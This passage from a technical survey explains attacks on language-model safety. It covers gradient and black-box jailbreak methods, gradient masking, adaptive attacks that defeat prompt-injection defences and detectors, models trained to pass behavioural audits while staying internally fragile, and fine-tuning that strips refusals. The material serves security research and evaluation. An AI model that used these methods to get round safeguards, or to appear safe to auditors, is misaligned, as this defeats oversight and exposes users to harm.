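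The gradient of the score with respect to each input is that input's weight. An attacker who can compute it moves every input in the direction that lowers the score, which changes the score by

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

The score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the model complies. In general, the score changes by $\varepsilon m n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the change to each input, $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs, so tiny changes to enough inputs can change the score by a large amount.

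Now suppose the attacker can't see the weights and chooses at random whether to raise or lower each input. Each change then moves the score up or down by 0.0001, and most of these movements cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is $0.0001\times\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01, so a typical attempt moves the score by about one-fiftieth of the required 0.5. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is below one in $10^{542}$. A tester could run a million random attempts without a success and conclude that the model was safe, even though one gradient step would break it.

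Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar difference in a network that classified handwritten digits. It misclassified 89.4% of images altered by a single step along the gradient signs. After training on images with random noise of the same size, the error rate on attacked images was still 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on gradient-perturbed images cut it to 17.9%.

A black-box attacker doesn't have to guess at random, however. If the interface returns the score $s$, the attacker can change one input at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. In the example, 10,001 queries reveal the sign of every weight, and the attacker can then make the same move as someone with the gradient. A cheaper approach tries $K$ random directions $u_k$ and averages the results:

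$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{s(x+hu_k)-s(x)}{h}\,u_k$$

Here $h$ is a small step, and using more directions makes the gradient estimate $\hat g$ more accurate. How well the method works depends on what the interface returns. If it rounds the score to three decimal places, a change of 0.0001 usually disappears. If it returns only whether the model refused, small changes to a request with a score of 0.5 give no information, and the attacker first has to find an input close to the boundary. Providers who return log-probabilities therefore make this kind of attack much easier.

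The linear example exaggerates the advantage of gradients for text. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a small amount such as 0.01, and people who write jailbreaks use their knowledge of language instead of choosing changes at random. The example is a better model of attacks on embeddings and hidden activations, where an attacker can make thousands of small changes at once.

### Gradient masking

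A failed gradient attack doesn't prove robustness either. In gradient masking, a model's gradients don't lead the attacker to successful inputs even though such inputs exist, so the attacker may wrongly conclude that there are none.

For example, thermometer encoding, an image defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.64 and 0.66 both become six ones followed by four zeros. Small changes in a pixel value usually leave the code unchanged, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The defence's designers built an attack that worked around the zero slope, and the classifier kept 50% accuracy against it.

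Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding when computing the output but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the slopes. These approximate slopes were good enough to cut accuracy to 0%. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The original results had contained a clue, because images optimised against a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, which meant that attackers without access to the defended model had done better than those with it.

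Seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on unhelpful gradients of this kind. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partially. Some of the seven changed the image or the network at random, so each gradient was correct for only one random choice. Athalye and colleagues got around this by averaging gradients over many random choices. The designers of one such defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but averaging cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

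The same paper lists five warning signs of masking:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker could have run the black-box attack |
| One large step beats many small steps | Extra steps should improve the search |
| Attacks with no limit on the change sometimes fail | An attacker who can change everything should always succeed |
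| Random sampling finds inputs that gradients miss | The gradient should be a better guide than chance |
| A looser limit does not raise the success rate | Every input allowed before is still allowed |

Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 results show a mild case of the first sign. Their adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of images perturbed with the original network's gradients, but 17.9% of those perturbed with its own.

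A model can pass all five checks and still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun to treat the checks as a sufficient test. They argue that the checks can't be sufficient because they don't cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had also warned that the list might be incomplete.

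Gradient masking can occur in models with no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary image classifiers to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard gradient attacks on three of the models sometimes failed, even with no limit on how much they could change the image, because the computed gradients were zero for numerical reasons. The attacks began to work when the researchers switched to a loss based on the difference between the logits.

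The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific defence being tested. By 2020, nearly all new image defences came with some test of this kind, up from about a third in 2018. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 defences they examined, using existing tools. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had minimised a loss that was a poor measure of the attack's success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Attacks that try to make a chat model give one fixed reply have the same flaw. In some cases, black-box attacks that used only the model's scores worked where gradient-based attacks did not.

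Few image defences have survived this scrutiny. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it takes a lot of computation for large models. Some defences have a mathematical guarantee, but it typically covers only changes too small for a person to notice.

For chat models, the third warning sign in the table is the most useful, and it led Schwinn and Geisler to retest circuit breakers. The first sign is harder to interpret for text, because gradient searches over tokens often do badly even on undefended models. On the Llama-3 model that Wertheizer and colleagues defended, GCG succeeded 1% of the time. TAP, a black-box attack in which language models propose and score prompts, succeeded 42% of the time. GCG had done no better before they added the defence, so the defence can't have caused the gap. A tester who relied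 on GCG alone would have missed a serious weakness in both versions.

### Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

Nasr and colleagues argued that by 2025, language model researchers had largely forgotten these lessons. Developers tested defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks or ran standard attacks without adapting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose 12 published defences and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work.

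All the automated attacks repeatedly propose prompts, score the results and use the best prompts to propose more. In the reinforcement-learning version, which broke circuit breakers, the attacking model had 32 sessions for each request, with five attempts per session to improve a prompt. In the search version, one language model rewrote promising prompts and another criticised them. The researchers also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, which attracted more than 500 people.

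Most of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email hijack a model working for someone else. Only circuit breakers and RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt, targeted harmful requests from the user. The table gives results for defences for which the paper reports an attack success rate.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
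|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's instructions | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Redirect harmful activations | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
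| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

By contrast, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

MELON shows how much an attacker can gain by knowing a defense's design. It runs the model once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as the result of an injected instruction. When the attacker didn't know this, the search sometimes found text that triggered the action only in the normal run. An attacker who knew the design could search for such text from the start, and the success rate rose from 76% to 95%. Using this knowledge requires no gradients, so a company that publishes its design gives attackers this advantage even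 if it hides its weights.

The experiment didn't test whether white-box attacks beat black-box ones, though these results are sometimes taken as evidence that they do. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, RPO, where the gradient attack reached 96% and reinforcement learning 98%. They consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable and generally recommend the other methods. They did show that surviving a fixed list of prompts doesn't establish even black-box robustness.

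People remained the strongest attackers. On a selection of the tasks, the competitors together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. We can't infer much about an individual attacker from this gap, because it compares hundreds of people competing for money with one program. But a company whose automated attacks all fail should still expect the public to find one that works.

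### Models that refuse but are fragile inside

Under the inclusion argument, a model could pass every black-box test and still fail after the slightest internal change. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) set out to build such a model in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what ordinary tests can certify and what an intervention can bring out.

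They started with three small open models that refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned a harmful version of each. Subtracting the safe model's average activations from the harmful model's at a middle layer gave a direction $\hat d$. They then trained a third version with three aims. It should answer normally and refuse harmful requests, its middle-layer activations should resemble the harmful model's, and it should comply when someone adds a small push:

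$$h' = h + 0.06\,\rho\,\hat d$$

Here $h$ is the activation at that layer and $\rho$ is the typical length of such an activation, so the push is 6% of that length. The same push had little effect on the original models.

In each table cell, the first number is for the original model and the second is for the modified one. Every row except the last gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

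| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| Simple jailbreaks | 7% → 0% | 0% → 33% | 20% → 27% |
| PGD on the activations | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Random push of the same size | 1% → 0% | 5% → 1% | 12% → 7% |
| Push along $\hat d$ | 0% → 96% | 8% → 83% | 17% → 88% |
| Fine-tuning steps until 80% compliance | 10 → 5 | 16.7 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

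On plain requests, the modified models looked slightly safer than the originals. The researchers trained the models to respond to a push along $\hat d$, so its success mainly confirms that the training worked. PGD is the more important test because it wasn't given the direction. It searched for one, using a push of the same size, and succeeded on most requests. Random pushes almost never worked, for the same reason that random signs fail in the linear example. Gemma's activations have 2,304 numbers, so the cosine similarity between a random direction and any particular one is typically about 0.02.

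The fine-tuning result also held for harmful examples from a separate dataset, on which the modified Gemma reached 80% compliance after 13.3 steps on average, compared with 20 for the original. The researchers checked compliance only every five steps, so the models recorded as reaching 80% at step 5 may have reached it earlier.

Jiang and colleagues also propose a score for fragility, the Latent Vulnerability Score. For each request, it divides the loss of harmlessness caused by a perturbation $\delta$ by the logarithm of the perturbation's size:

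$$\mathrm{LVS} = \frac{\max(S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}},\,0)}{\log(1+\|\delta\|)+10^{-4}}$$

where $S$ is a reward model's rating of how harmless the answer is. The modified models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals at the targeted layer. A low score is ambiguous, because a model that already gives harmful answers has no harmlessness left to lose and scores close to zero.

The black-box test was weak, using only 15 jailbreak prompts built from six simple templates. The modified Llama model answered five and the original none. That difference could be due to chance, but a careful auditor would have followed it up. GCG succeeded on 52% of 25 requests with the modified Llama model and 16% with the original. GCG uses gradients to find its suffixes, but the suffixes are ordinary text, so a more thorough black-box search might also have exposed the modified model.

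The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations without changing them, to tell refusals from compliant answers in the original model. It worked equally well in the modified model, but it read activations from the answer, where the modified model was refusing normally. At the end of the prompt, the modified model's middle-layer activations had moved at least 98% of the way from the safe model's to the harmful model's. A probe there might have detected the change, though the researchers needed a harmful version of the model to know which direction to measure.

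The experiment proves that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Jiang and colleagues looked for similar fragility in four released models with safety training and found a modest sign of it in one, Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 requests after a push along its refusal direction, compared with 8 after a random push.

The circuit breaker version of Llama-3 complied with none of the 60 requests in any of the tests. A better embedding attack had already broken that model on every request, so this result shows only that these particular searches failed. A white-box audit can also give false reassurance, and its attacks need the same tuning as any others.

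### Transfer between models

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can still get some of the benefits of gradients by optimising a prompt on a different model, though the prompt may not work on the target. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore includes, in its black-box evaluation of defences, white-box attacks whose prompts can be reused on other models.

How well attacks transfer between models varies greatly. Wertheizer and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on 20 open models and tried 2,000 of the resulting prompts on each of their targets. The prompts succeeded 36% of the time on undefended Mistral and 1.1% of the time after the researchers applied their defence. *Adversarial Reframing* (2026), citing earlier work, describes transfer between different architectures as weak.

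Wertheizer and colleagues also asked whether similar models are vulnerable to the same prompts. They measured similarity by checking whether two models place the same harmful requests in the same positions relative to one another. The rank correlation between similarity and how well prompts transferred was 0.91 among models from the same family and −0.34 between families. The researchers attribute transfer to a representation that models share, but the negative correlation is hard to reconcile with that as a general explanation. A tester can learn something from a similar model in the target's family but can't use similarity to choose among models from other families.

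A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of safety because the attacker never optimised the prompt against the target model. On the two largest models that Wertheizer and colleagues defended, transferred prompts succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, but PGD on the embeddings still succeeded at least 40% of the time.

### From a white-box weakness to a usable prompt

The same two models show why a white-box weakness need not matter to an attacker who can only submit text. When Wertheizer and colleagues ran GCG on them with full access to the weights, it succeeded 2% of the time on one and never on the other. The embedding attack found vectors that broke the models, but GCG rarely found text that did the same. An attacker without the weights would have to find a working suffix by transfer or trial and error, and then get it past any input filters.

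A defence can therefore fail in the white-box setting and still make a hosted model safer. For this reason, *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested image defences against adaptive black-box attackers, after other researchers had concentrated on white-box attacks. Jiang and colleagues modified their models and are careful not to claim that prompts alone can exploit the weakness.

But a model that is fragile to internal attacks may also be vulnerable to text attacks. GCG broke the modified Llama model more often than the original, and among searches that reached their target, the median number of steps was 21 for the modified model and 166 for the original. Readable prompts, as well as embedding attacks, eventually defeated circuit breakers. A white-box result is best treated as a warning about where text attacks might succeed, and testers then have to run text attacks to find out whether they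 do.

### When black-box results are enough

A successful black-box attack is enough to reject a claim of white-box robustness, because an attacker with the weights can use the same prompts to get harmful answers.

Failed black-box attacks can support a narrower decision, such as whether to offer a model through a text interface while keeping the weights private. For that, the tests need to match what attackers can do. Testers should know how the defence works, adapt their attacks to it, make as many attempts as a serious attacker could, and include prompts transferred from other models. If the interface returns log-probabilities, they should use those too. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that skilled people should also attack the model, since people found weaknesses that automated attacks missed.

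Sampling can also put an upper bound on how often a model gives harmful answers in ordinary use. If 1,000 requests drawn at random from real traffic produce no harmful answers, the true rate for that traffic is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't cover a new jailbreak, because people who learn of one start sending requests unlike those in the sample.

A company that hosts its own model can watch for such changes, block accounts and update the safeguard. It can't do this for copies that other people have downloaded, and those people can use every white-box attack. Black-box results are therefore not enough to decide whether to release the weights, or to estimate the harm if someone steals them.

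## How fine-tuning removes refusals

Anyone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it until it refuses almost no requests. After that, they don't need a special prompt or a change to the model's activations. Attackers can use the same method that developers used to train the model to refuse.

### The same loss with different answers

Fine-tuning starts from the weights $\theta$ of the finished chat model. It looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes a set of example answers $a_i$ more probable after their requests $x_i$:

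$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log p(a_i\mid x_i;\,\theta+\Delta\theta)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss $L$ from the first section, summed over $m$ examples. Minimising it is refusal training when the answers are refusals and harmful fine-tuning when they comply with harmful requests.

For a single token, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=\begin{cases}p_j-1 & \text{for the token in the example}\\ p_j & \text{for every other token}\end{cases}$$

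Suppose the example answer to the lock request opens with "First". The model gives that word a probability of 0.001 and gives 0.99 to "I", the start of "I can't help with that." The slopes of the loss with respect to their logits are −0.999 and 0.99, so a gradient descent step raises the logit of "First", lowers that of "I" by about as much, and hardly affects the rest. These changes are largest when the model refuses most confidently, and they shrink as compliance becomes likely.

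The effect of fine-tuning on refusals is easiest to follow in log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability that the model complies. In an invented example, the model starts at log-odds of −6.9 and each update adds 2.

| Updates | Log-odds | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 | −4.9 | 0.7% |
| 2 | −2.9 | 5.2% |
| 3 | −0.9 | 28.9% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 75.0% |

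The first and fourth updates move the log-odds of compliance equally, but the first barely changes the probability of compliance, while the fourth raises it by 46 percentage points. A tester who looked only at the answers after one update would probably see nothing but refusals.

Measured attack success rates follow a similar curve, although real updates vary in size. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. In log-odds, these rates are roughly −4.2, −1.2, 1.2 and 2.0, so the first four steps added more than one unit each on average, and the last two added about 0.4 each. The comparison is loose, because a success rate is the share of requests the model complies with, not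 the probability that it complies with any one of them.

A small amount of fine-tuning is enough to remove refusals partly because each example makes the model more likely to start answering instead of refusing, so the effects add up and carry over to requests that were not in the training data. The model can already write the rest of the answer, so fine-tuning does not have to teach it that. The attacker's task is also easier than the developer's, because refusal training has to teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, while the attacker only needs a model that answers both.

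### The 2023 results

Two papers from 2023 showed how little fine-tuning it takes to remove refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama 2 7B on their own machines. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then tested it on 330 other requests from 11 categories. GPT-4 rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share rated 5.

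| | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on 10 examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps for Llama 2. Companies that fine-tune models for their customers therefore face the same problem as developers who release weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists such services among an attacker's possible points of access.

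Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that refusals were no harder to remove from a larger model. The 70B model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 5 afterwards. It refused somewhat more often when asked to infringe copyright, a category missing from the fine-tuning data, but it still refused only 1.9% of all 886 requests. The work used one GPU and cost less than $200. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single GPU.

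These models are now obsolete, and the results provide little evidence about how today's models behave before anyone modifies them. Researchers have since focused on why the method works and have proposed several partly compatible explanations.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper argues that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of everything that follows:

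$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\times p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.0009, and the model looks safe. If fine-tuning then raises the first factor to 0.75 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability becomes 0.675.

To see whether real models work like this, the researchers compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from. They fed both the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

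$$D=\sum_j p_{\text{chat}}(j)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(j)}{p_{\text{base}}(j)}$$

$D$ is zero when the two models predict the same thing. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, $D$ was far higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. During fine-tuning on harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were also largest at the first tokens, so fine-tuning had the most effect there.

Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to refuse later in a response. People who write example refusals don't normally start with half a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces harmful text, so there is almost nothing to penalise later in the response.

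The strongest evidence for this account comes from experiments that set the first tokens of the answer directly. When the researchers began the pretrained Llama 2's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot," the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though this model had no safety training. When they gave the chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

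But shallowness can't be the whole explanation. The researchers trained a version of Llama 2 to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, and the five-token attack then succeeded only 2.8% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful data still removed this version's refusals, though less completely in several cases. An attacker who can change the weights can presumably undo a deeper refusal too, with more training.

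How far safety training reaches into a response also depends on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. This helped the models resist attacks that supply the opening of the response.

### A small part of the weights

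A second account is that refusals depend on a small part of the model's weights, so an attacker would not have to change much to remove them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which deleting 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, destroyed its safety behaviour. Deleting similar shares of other weights left its capabilities intact. Arditi and colleagues removed refusals by deleting a single direction from the activations, which is consistent with this account.

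*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates where in a model fine-tuning weakens refusals. It measures sharpness, which is how much the probability of a correct answer changes when a block of weights is shifted slightly in the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold in an output matrix of the last layer and fell in the middle layers. For answers to science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer.

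They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the point where the model picks the first token of its answer. Copying the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. They conclude that the last layer is the main cause of the lost refusals, but this experiment can't show that. The model converts the last layer's activation directly into logits, so copying it would restore almost the whole preference wherever in the network the damage arose.

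Other measurements suggest that the change starts before the last layer. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, compared fine-tuned models that had lost refusals with models that had kept them. The two groups' activations began to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, depending on the model. Refusal may well depend on a small part of the weights, but the evidence doesn't show that this part is limited to the last layer.

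### What fine-tuning leaves in place

On the third account, refusal is a thin layer over capabilities that fine-tuning leaves intact. Lermen and colleagues' 70B model scored 62% on MMLU before losing its refusals and 63% after. A few gradient steps on ten examples are also too few to teach a model the contents of 330 harmful answers in 11 categories, so most of that content must have come from pretraining.

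If fine-tuning only uncovers a model's existing ability to produce harmful answers, weakening that ability first should make the fine-tuned model less harmful. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this by pruning models to weaken the ability and then fine-tuning them on harmless data. After fine-tuning, the pruned Llama 3.1 8B had a StrongREJECT score of 0.036, compared with 0.300 for the unpruned model. Pruning helped less on larger models, lowering the score only from 0.224 to 0.153 on Qwen2.5 32B.

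A related question is whether a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained probes on eight chat models and then applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. They read the activations at two points, the last token of the request and the last formatting token before the answer. At each point, they measured how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests were:

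$$d'=\frac{\text{mean score, harmful}-\text{mean score, harmless}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

The table gives the median $d'$ after fine-tuning as a share of its original value.

| | End of the request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Refusals kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before fine-tuning, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer, harmful requests had shifted towards the probe's harmless side, and those that a model then answered had shifted furthest. The separation remaining at this point was smaller where compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87).

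The probe's task was easy because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. On requests from other sources, the models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request. Probing also can't establish whether a model uses the information the probe detects. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, but they show that a model can lose its refusals without losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

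Harmful fine-tuning may do more damage to refusal itself. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples moved the directions associated with refusal, rather than only reducing the model's use of them. This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' results if harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, as Zhao and colleagues found.

Some researchers say that the original safety training survives fine-tuning. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten refusals brought the attack success rate back to 0%. Supplying the opening of a refusal, without any training, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% on one model. They take this as a sign that the internal representations of safety remain. However, a refusal opening had worked just as well on the pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training.

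The same doubt applies to *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026), which studies small reasoning models made by training Llama and Qwen models on long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. A safety-oriented prompt cut the 8B model's harmful answers from 29% to 1% on one benchmark, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 88% to 77%. Pruning the neurons most active in reasoning also made the models safer, whereas random pruning didn't. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training masks the safety mechanism without removing it. But they also say that these models, unlike many fine-tuned ones, did not start from safety-trained versions. The prompt and the pruning may therefore have restored behaviour that models learn in pretraining, from the many refusals and warnings in ordinary text.

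### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of answers with the top harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another general set, had a slightly smaller effect on both models.

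Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models with up to 32 billion parameters. They counted refusals as weakened when compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Across seven models, LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, compared with 18 for Dolly and 15 for a set of coding instructions. Training on two task-specific sets, school mathematics and medical exam questions, mostly did not weaken refusals. For example, after training on Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B gave a plan when asked how to rob a bank, but it still refused after training on the mathematics problems.

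However, the outcome depends on more than the type of data. The same mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points on OLMo 2 13B. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the result by a median of 5 points and once by 26, so a developer who tests one fine-tuned model can't assume that the next will behave the same. Compliance rose less in Qwen3 32B, the largest model in the main set, than in most of the others. After training on general or coding instructions, it went from 2.1% to between 13% and 22% in Qwen3 32B, and from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% in Llama 3.1 8B. These two models come from different families, so comparing them can't establish that size was the reason.

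The fine-tuning method also affects how often a model refuses. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca, either updating all the weights or using LoRA. The table gives the attack success rates.

| | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

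With only 100 examples, LoRA did no harm. The 75.4% figure needs a caveat because the same training cut Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. A loss of that size suggests unusually aggressive training, although Guo and colleagues call the general damage mild. The Qwen result is better evidence that refusals are especially fragile, because Qwen's MMLU score fell by less than five points.

It is less obvious why harmless examples remove refusals than why harmful ones do. Every harmless example teaches the model to start answering immediately. This training changes the model's internal state just before the answer, where Cao and colleagues saw the representations of harmful requests drift towards those of harmless ones, so some of the effect probably carries over to harmful requests.

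If refusal occupies a small part of the weights, however, most unrelated updates ought to miss it. Suppose refusal depends on 1,000 directions in a model with eight billion weights. A random update would put, on average, about one eight-millionth of its squared length into those directions. Springer and colleagues argue that this reassurance fails because training doesn't move in a straight line. They approximate the loss of safety from a change $\Delta\theta$ as

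$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, has large values in the few sensitive directions. Even if the first step avoids these directions, the curvature of the new task's loss can bend later steps towards them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as $t^2$ early in training, where $t$ is training time. The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, and so with $t^4$. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16.

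The theorem assumes that the curvature points in the required direction and that the model's safety behaviour is already optimal. It explains how harmless training could break refusals but doesn't predict how often this will happen. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists another possible explanation, called elasticity, in which pretraining uses so much more data than safety training that further training quickly pulls the model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

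Some fine-tuning examples have gradients that resemble those of harmful examples, and these are often blamed for the loss of refusals. Avoiding them reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least resemblance, the attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%.

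### Similarity to the original safety data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (ACL 2026), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues looked instead at the data used for the original safety training. They suspected that refusals would be less durable if this data resembled the data later used for fine-tuning. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own chat models from the pretrained Llama 2 7B and 13B.

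The researchers started with 7,774 harmful prompts paired with responses from Meta's chat model. For each later fine-tuning task, they ranked these pairs by the cosine similarity between their activations and those of the task's examples. They then trained separate models on the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar pairs, the least similar pairs, or a random selection. They fine-tuned every model on the task and measured how often it gave harmful answers to a standard set of requests. One of the four tasks used only 100 harmful answers, and another used only 100 harmless lists. The other two used Alpaca and SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries.

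The paper's main result is that low similarity reduced harmful answers by up to 10.33%, which means percentage points. This figure matches the 13B model with 5,000 safety examples, which gave harmful answers 80.33% of the time after fine-tuning on SAMSum if the safety data was similar and 70.00% if it wasn't. The low-similarity models did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons without added defences, but the median gap was only about four points. The largest gap was 11.66 points, more than the reported maximum, on the 13B model with 1,000 safety examples and harmful fine-tuning data. The low-similarity model did worse only on the 7B model with 5,000 safety examples and harmful fine-tuning data, by 2.67 points.

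Some of the main reported gap may have existed before fine-tuning. Averaged over the four tasks, the 13B models with 5,000 similar examples started with 16.67% harmful answers, and those with dissimilar examples started with 10.33%. The 7B models started with nearly equal rates, so their smaller gaps are a better test of the effect of similarity. In those models, low similarity reduced the rate of harmful answers by 3 to 7 percentage points on Alpaca and SAMSum.

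Hsiung and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data similar to a model's safety data activates the same internal pathways, so fine-tuning overwrites the weights that hold the safety training. They recommend that companies offering fine-tuning compare a customer's data with the safety data of several models and choose the model whose safety data is least similar. They also advise keeping safety data private, since an attacker could imitate it.

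The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the 7B model gave harmful answers 55.0% of the time with the 1,000 most similar safety examples, 47.7% with the 1,000 least similar, and 29.7% with all 7,774.

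## What fine-tuning does to models protected by representation methods

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT) act on a model's activations, which was supposed to make them harder to get around than ordinary refusal training. But neither method trains a model to withstand changes to its weights. Two large comparisons found that fine-tuning removes most of the protection, though in a smaller study it mostly failed to do so on a model trained with circuit breakers.

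### Why the protection might not last

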